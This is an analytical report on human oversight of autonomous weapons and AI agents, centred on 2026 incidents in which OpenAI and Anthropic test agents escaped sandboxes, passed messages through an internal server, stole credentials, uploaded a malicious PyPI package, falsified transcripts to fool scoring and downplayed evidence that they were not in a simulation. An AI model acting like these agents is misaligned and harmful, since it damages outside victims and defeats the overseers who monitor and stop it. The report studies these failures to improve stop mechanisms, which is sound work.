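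There is much less evidence about drones in the war in Ukraine. Some can steer themselves to a target after an operator has selected it, so if the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene during the last part of the flight. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure covers missed targets and does not show how often the software attacks a civilian car by mistake. Armies also publish many videos of hits and few of attacks that were called off, so the footage is a poor guide to how often people intervene.

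### People who held back

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alerts. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later.

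Petrov's reasoning was sound, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be real about 9% of the time. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while false alarms typically showed just a handful, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Petrov could therefore learn a lot by asking what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crew could learn less from that question, because a real attack on a radar might consist of a single anti-radiation missile.

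Petrov's position also differed from that of someone supervising an attacking agent. The warning system only reported launches, and Soviet missiles would stay in their silos unless people decided to fire them. Waiting was fairly safe and would bring more evidence, since radar would detect real warheads as they came closer. If an operator on the loop waits, the agent continues, and the damage may be the first clear evidence. Petrov's decision is therefore a better argument for approval gates than for relying on a person to stop an operation already under way.

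The Vincennes investigation records two examples of restraint. When the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers had permission to fire and his air adviser was asking him to. He held off because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an attacking fighter might emit, and fired only as the aircraft came within about ten miles. A few minutes earlier, his crew had challenged an Iranian military patrol aircraft by radio. The aircraft's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would keep clear, and the Vincennes left them alone.

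The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, was watching the same airliner and judged that it was no threat. He considered how far it would pass from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar signals. Two of his crew identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims, though the officer they say they told did not recall hearing this. The captain's judgment shows that someone with much the same information could reach the right answer in the time available, although the comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, who was in a gunfight and had the aircraft coming towards him.

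### The selection problem

Armed forces investigate shootdowns of airliners and allies far more thoroughly than they investigate decisions not to fire. Petrov's case became public only in the 1990s, and the restraint shown aboard the USS Sides is on record because the USS Vincennes fired. Cases chosen for their bad outcomes can show how oversight fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

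The Patriot figures illustrate this. Crews fired on two friendly aircraft during some 41,000 sorties, about one in 20,000. That is a rate of accidents per flight, and it does not tell us how good the crews were at rejecting false alarms. For that we would need to know how many false alarms they faced, which the Defense Science Board's public summary does not give:

| False alarms that crews faced | Times they correctly held fire | Share they caught |
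|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 200 | 198 | 99% |

The same two shootdowns fit a crew that approves everything and a crew that catches nearly every error.

The selection of cases that become known can also make oversight look better than it is. Investigators and journalists looked closely at Minab because so many children died in one place. A missile that hits an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated record may attract no attention. If 1% of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month were mistakes, that would be 130 mistakes, and most might never become public. Since some successes and some failures are missing from the record, it is hard to tell whether the known cases make oversight look better or worse than it is.

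Armed forces could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those where nothing went wrong. Combat systems can record enough detail for this, as the Vincennes tapes recorded individual button presses. Reviewers should judge each decision before learning how it turned out, because a clue looks more obvious to someone who knows the aircraft was an airliner. If they found no serious mistake in 300 decisions, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Confirming a rate as low as one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 decisions, so inquiries into disasters will remain the main evidence about the rarest mistakes.

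## Cyber agents that went beyond their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published the dates its staff received warnings and what they decided. The record is less detailed than the one from the USS Vincennes, but OpenAI's staff had weeks to act, compared with minutes for the ship's crew.

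The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test with nearly 200 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and to get onto the internet.

### Six weeks of warnings

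The break-in began on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal passwords from Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's technical report describes four earlier occasions when staff could have intervened:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Nothing on record | About 46 days |
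| 27 June | Agents were scanning the research network | Advised that the test need not stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of Artifactory | Took the server offline and repaired it | 6 days |
| 7 July | The repaired server was running | Restarted the cyber tests | 4 days |

An internal OpenAI team had a clear signal of the agents' behaviour in late May. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the agents. The team did not understand how serious the behaviour was, and probably also had no way to reach someone with the authority to act on it.

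That delay did more damage than a missed stop usually does, because some of the models were still in training. The research model that later led the attack trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate and for probing their surroundings. An intervention in May might have kept the model from learning some of this behavior.

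The 27 June alert gave staff the best chance to prevent the break-in. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Although staff had most of the important facts, those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. They may have considered that agents in a hacking test are expected to scan things, and that no outside company had reported any harm. But OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, and no task required them to reach other machines through the package server. The staff seem to have identified the source of the activity without asking what it might lead to.

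A pause would have done far less harm than a break-in, so even a small doubt would have justified one. It is less clear whether the on-call staff also lacked the authority to order a pause. They "advised", which may mean that the decision was somebody else's. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so the old rules were probably unclear.

The agents kept their control of Artifactory for another week. Staff discovered this control only after the agents' heavy use made the server stop working late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July.

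This response was quick and firm, but it dealt with the server, not the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server wiped the board, but only as a side effect.

The repairs closed the old route, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. They still had unsolvable tasks and the same reasons to cheat, so they looked for another route after the first was closed.

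The restart would have been a natural place for an approval gate. Somebody could have been required to explain why the agents had attacked the last server before giving them a repaired one. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person considered.

Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the break-in by itself. OpenAI did pause its cyber tests in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Stopping in June would have helped by allowing two weeks to find out what the agents were doing, if someone had used the time for that.

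Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

### The break-in and Hugging Face's response

Between 8 and 13 July, OpenAI lacked a warning signal. Its monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The company mentions no alert from the blocked attempt.

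On Saturday 11 July, agents obtained Hugging Face's passwords at 04:38 UTC and ran their first command on its computers at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. A security team that did not work weekends would have missed nearly all of the break-in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that connecting several of these alerts revealed the intrusion. According to the company's later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools gave signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face received the signals early but connected them only after the agents had spread.

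The company has not said exactly when it detected the agents' activity. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command and after the company's security team had cut the agents' network access. Staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, starting on 9 July. The early ones took place on other organisations' machines, where the agents were preparing. noze gives the daily totals:

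| Day | Recovered actions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

On Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. If Hugging Face had cut their access at midnight that night, a day and a half after the first theft, it would have prevented about 5,000 actions. That is less than a third of the total, but it includes some of the worst harm, the copying of the company's private source code early on Monday.

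The agents did less damage than their access allowed. According to Schneier's quotation, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. They also read some operational records of search queries.

Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems, but it could not stop them from running. From 13 to 19 July, agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network. The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face acted. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. They do not know why. Unless someone at OpenAI ended those runs on purpose, the attack weakened partly by luck.

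To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much like a request for help with an attack. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. This also helped with the clean-up, because the company had to know which secrets were stolen before it could replace them, and a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of them, according to noze.

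Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported the attack to the police. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The announcement was another signal that OpenAI missed. It came less than two weeks after OpenAI's own security-test agents had taken over a server, and it described an attack by autonomous agents that seemed to use security-research software. Many other groups could have run such agents, so the connection is much easier to see in hindsight. Still, OpenAI might have confirmed or ruled it out that day by searching its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face.

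OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords while investigating its own network and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI recognised the link when Hugging Face replied that it already had, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. The public learned on 21 July, five days after the first announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

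### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's investigation had started because of something else. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, its security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory accounts. It was 5:03 in the morning in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. The agents carried on for hours:

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal more credentials and use some to read 956 stored secrets |
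| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of the machine on which Artifactory runs |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solves a hacking task in the intended way |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Staff begin stopping the runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. After a few more hours, OpenAI might have lost all ability to monitor the agents.

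OpenAI has not published when someone first read the alert, when they understood it, or who gave the order to stop. The five and a half hours therefore cover both understanding the alert and deciding what to do, and perhaps some time before anyone read it. The earlier alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on a weekend. That may be a coincidence, but a company that runs agents over the weekend needs people on duty who can stop them.

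This case is a fair test of OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a page. A page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the next theft in the table. A monitor did raise an alert, so the estimate doesn't rely on guessing whether one would have, but it does assume that someone would have answered the page and that the pause would have worked.

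The second assumption is doubtful, because stopping the agents was slow. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs. OpenAI fully blocked new ExploitGym runs that day.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had ended all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

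At this stage, OpenAI lacked an adequate stop mechanism and did not have a complete list of what was running. In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute ended every run within an hour of its alert, but its test had only 122 runs, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. An organisation that can launch so many agents needs a stop mechanism that works at the same scale.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

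Simple arithmetic gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. On the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours. Even if a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of them, independently, the chance of missing all 50 would be

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. The agents also wrote quite openly about what they were doing, which made a monitor's work easier.

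The claim still warrants some skepticism, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation and because the monitors' misses are unlikely to be independent. If one agent's reasoning makes an attack sound harmless, the reasoning of 50 similar agents may well do the same.

Anthropic ran its own monitors on one of its incidents. It reports that its new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

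Paging someone 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would still have been too late to prevent an earlier break-in. According to OpenAI's timeline, at 08:30 UTC on 9 July the agents broke into a test application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud-computing service. That was 44 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's passwords.

The main difficulty is that the claim concerns paging staff, which does not itself stop a run. On 27 June OpenAI had a correct alert two weeks ahead, and its staff investigated, but the run continued. Had the new rule applied that day, the result would have depended on how staff understood "false positive". They knew the scanning was real, but someone who has traced an alert to a hacking test could easily dismiss it as false because the test is meant to involve hacking. A safer rule would require staff to confirm that the agents' actions are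 authorized.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. They involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026).

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The first review had used AI agents to search for relevant runs, and the agents had missed a set of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

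Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of these runs while they were happening. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, the organisations affected by the first three incidents had not noticed anything either. The seven runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people had at least 70 hours in total to step in. They had no signal that they needed to, so the other requirements for an intervention never became relevant.

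The delays before anybody noticed were far longer than OpenAI's:

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Who noticed, and when | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days |
| The same break-in | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| AI Security Institute's test | 25 July | The institute, on 28 July | 3 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | Anthropic, in late July | 3 months |
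| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | 7 months |

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the site had reported breaches at three laboratories through one vendor that summer. A laboratory that hands its tests to a contractor may therefore leave the contractor as the only one able to notice an open connection, unless the two agree on who checks.

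Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It did so in four runs, and nobody intervened between them. None of the instructions stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so a written list of permitted targets might have helped. Software that enforced such a list would not have depended on Claude's judgement.

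One of the models, an internal research model, did stop on its own. It had broken into other organisations' accounts on the assumption that it was in a copy of the internet, and ended the attack once it recognised that the internet was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same run, it kept attacking in most of the replays. The stop was therefore partly luck, and an operator couldn't have counted on it.

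An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others. If this account is right, a working way to abort might have prevented the harm even if nobody had noticed a problem.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

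PyPI's automatic systems removed the package after about an hour, without a person having to recognise what was happening. This was the only stop imposed from outside in any of the four incidents. An hour is quick compared with three months, but the removal came too late for the machines that had already installed the package.

Mythos 5 was also the hardest of these models to dissuade. In replays, clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even at the lower rate, someone still needs to be able to stop the agent.

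The six runs found in the first review, out of 141,006, are about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how readily Claude attacks outsiders, because many of the runs may never have had a working connection, or may have had a task that Claude could solve without one.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Nearly everything known about the human decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI's accounts include many details that embarrass the company, which makes them more believable, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and its first statement presented the company more favorably than its later report did. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the team had discovered an attack on OpenAI's own network and learned of the link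 to Hugging Face a day later.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's response. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and OpenAI set the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July. The alert of 27 June falls within that period, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. No independent investigator has therefore published an assessment of why the on-call staff let the run continue.

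OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

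Hugging Face's timeline is a useful check on OpenAI's account because it comes from the victim, but OpenAI contributed to it. The two companies agree on the general course of events and differ on some of the times. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents had full control of an outside machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command on what appears to be the same machine at 08:30. The gap of four and a half hours is small compared with delays that run to days, but it would affect a judgment of whether a faster response could have arrived in time.

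Some of the agents' records are unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they read had falsified parts of them. The cases they found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring, not people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' findings, unless the two are describing different logs.

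Anthropic has also changed its account of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had written that it believed everything was simulated. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that Claude had played down strong evidence to the contrary, and regretted taking Claude's stated belief at face value.

Both companies ran these tests without the safeguards in their released products, so the incidents are a poor guide to what ordinary customers should expect. They are more relevant to authorised offensive operations, because a lawful operator would probably also have to switch off safeguards that would block its agent's attacks.

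METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

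## What laws, military directives and voluntary commitments require

METR can examine Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed. Governments could require such access, and they could require armies and companies to keep a working way to stop their agents. So far, their most detailed rules on how to stop a system apply to weapons, and hardly any public rules cover offensive cyber agents.

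### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It bans neither kind but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

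Judgement is a looser requirement than approval. A commander who thinks carefully about where, when and why to release a weapon has exercised judgement, even if nobody can approve or stop the attack that follows. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgement may differ from one weapon or battlefield to another. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that nobody has defined the phrase, and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

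The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Suppose a commander gives a drone half an hour to find and attack a launcher in a valley, and a headwind delays it. When the half hour is up, the drone must break off or get further input from the operator. If the enemy is jamming its link, it can't get that input, so it must break off.

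This combines a preset limit with an approval gate, and the default is to stop. Like other preset limits, it doesn't help if civilians enter the valley in the twentieth minute.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". None of these provisions sets a time limit for a stop control to take effect, so one that took a minute to work could arguably comply even on a missile with twenty seconds of flight left.

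Senior Pentagon officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Both reviews happen long before any particular attack. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment such as missiles to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser would probably be exempt. These exceptions are understandable because a defender may have only seconds to respond, but they cover the kinds of system involved in the best-documented mistaken shootdowns. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

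### A revision that is overdue

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new update within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

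The memorandum also requires a review every year. The directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also proposes defining the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Software that finds and ranks targets may fall outside the directive because it isn't a weapon, and the missile that strikes them may count as semi-autonomous because a person approved its target. Software could therefore do nearly all the work before launch without anyone having built an "autonomous weapon". The proposed definition would bring the earlier stages under the same rule as the final one.

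A Senate committee took a more modest approach in June 2026. Its defence bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the phrase on its own but wouldn't settle its meaning.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but provides none.

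A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise goes further than the directive, which doesn't require a human in the loop for any attack, but how much oversight it adds depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

NSPM-11 also affects who can stop a military agent. The government must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a supplier may be the first to notice a fault that appears in many copies of its model, and it would need the government's approval before it could disable them. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does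 and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit for corrective action either.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. An off switch is of little use if nobody is monitoring the system. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not formal rules.

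### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under its final text, states should have safeguards against failures, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior". They should also train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

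The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. Its first version included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that commitment. The rest closely resembles the Pentagon's existing policy, so the declaration added little for the United States, though it may have added more for states that had no policy.

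States seek stronger rules mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In March 2026, the chair of its expert group circulated a draft that described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that finds, chooses and attacks a target "without intervention by a human operator".

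Many delegates wanted the text to require human control. The US delegation opposed that term and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak. The choice matters for stopping an attack, because a commander can exercise judgment and care before launch and then have no further influence. Control more naturally means that somebody can still change or halt what the weapon does, although a state could argue that strict limits on time and place are also a form of control.

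The expert group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but did not settle whether it would be binding. The treaty's members took up that question at a five-day review conference in Geneva in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

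The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and stresses that a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a UN resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 of them backed in October.

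Both reactions are reasonable. The group now has a mandate to write an instrument, which it did not have before, but the states that opposed binding rules this year can oppose them again in 2028. The treaty is about conventional weapons, so even a strong protocol would probably not cover an agent that breaks into computers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the most explicit legal requirement for a stop function. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to run a power grid or select job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", rather than merely halt.

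Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its output. The article explicitly requires the makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, because a person can know about it and still click "approve". The law also sets no minimum for how often an overseer must catch mistakes. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

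These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 will rarely apply to offensive action. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. A commercial agent that tests a bank's network isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't prevent the security firm in the earlier example from selling its agent in Europe without a stop button. The firm would still need the bank's permission under criminal law, and the bank could require a stop control in the contract.

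### The Commission's inquiries

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make. Makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

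By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The planned investigations are a response to the agents that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

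Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned to test its agents on Hugging Face or PyPI. On a narrow reading, the law would cover a company that deliberately tested an agent on the open internet but not one that let an agent out by mistake. That would be an odd result, and the Commission has a strong reason to reject that reading. It could argue, for instance, that the duty to reduce risks applies to the company's models as a whole, not just the versions on sale.

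An investigation that starts five months after a break-in is too late to stop the agent, but it could reveal what companies have so far chosen not to publish, such as why OpenAI's on-call staff let the 27 June run continue.

### State cyber operations

State-run cyber agents are the ones whose operators most clearly intend harm to someone else's computers, and they have the fewest public rules. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Pentagon's ethical principles, which apply to its AI in general, do require on paper that a military cyber agent have some means of being switched off. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and a secret annex, both due in early September. The August 2026 memorandum on operations by companies against foreign criminals doesn't rule out the use of agents.

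Other governments have published general principles. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, said in 2023 that its work is accountable, precise and calibrated. An agent that spreads to machines its operators did not choose would violate at least the principle of precision, but these principles predate such agents and include no procedure for stopping them.

In wartime, the law of armed conflict applies to cyber attacks. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those responsible for an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as binding on every state. It is less clear which cyber operations count as attacks. Many lawyers would exclude one that only copies data, and most state hacking happens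 in peacetime, when this law does not apply.

Secret rules may be stricter than the public ones. American approval procedures for offensive cyber operations are largely classified, and they might require a senior officer's consent at every stage. But outsiders cannot check whether officers follow these procedures or whether the stop mechanisms work.

The differences between operations are easier to see side by side:

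| Operation | Main public rule | What it requires for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| An American armed drone attacks a launcher | Directive 3000.09 | Procedures for deactivating it; it breaks off or asks if it can't keep to its limits |
| An American military agent attacks a network | The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | The ability to disengage or deactivate it |
| A security firm's agent tests a bank in the EU | Criminal law and the contract | Whatever the bank has insisted on |
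| An AI company tests a model's hacking skills | EU rules on general-purpose models, unless the research exemption applies | Reduction of serious risks, with no particular stop function |

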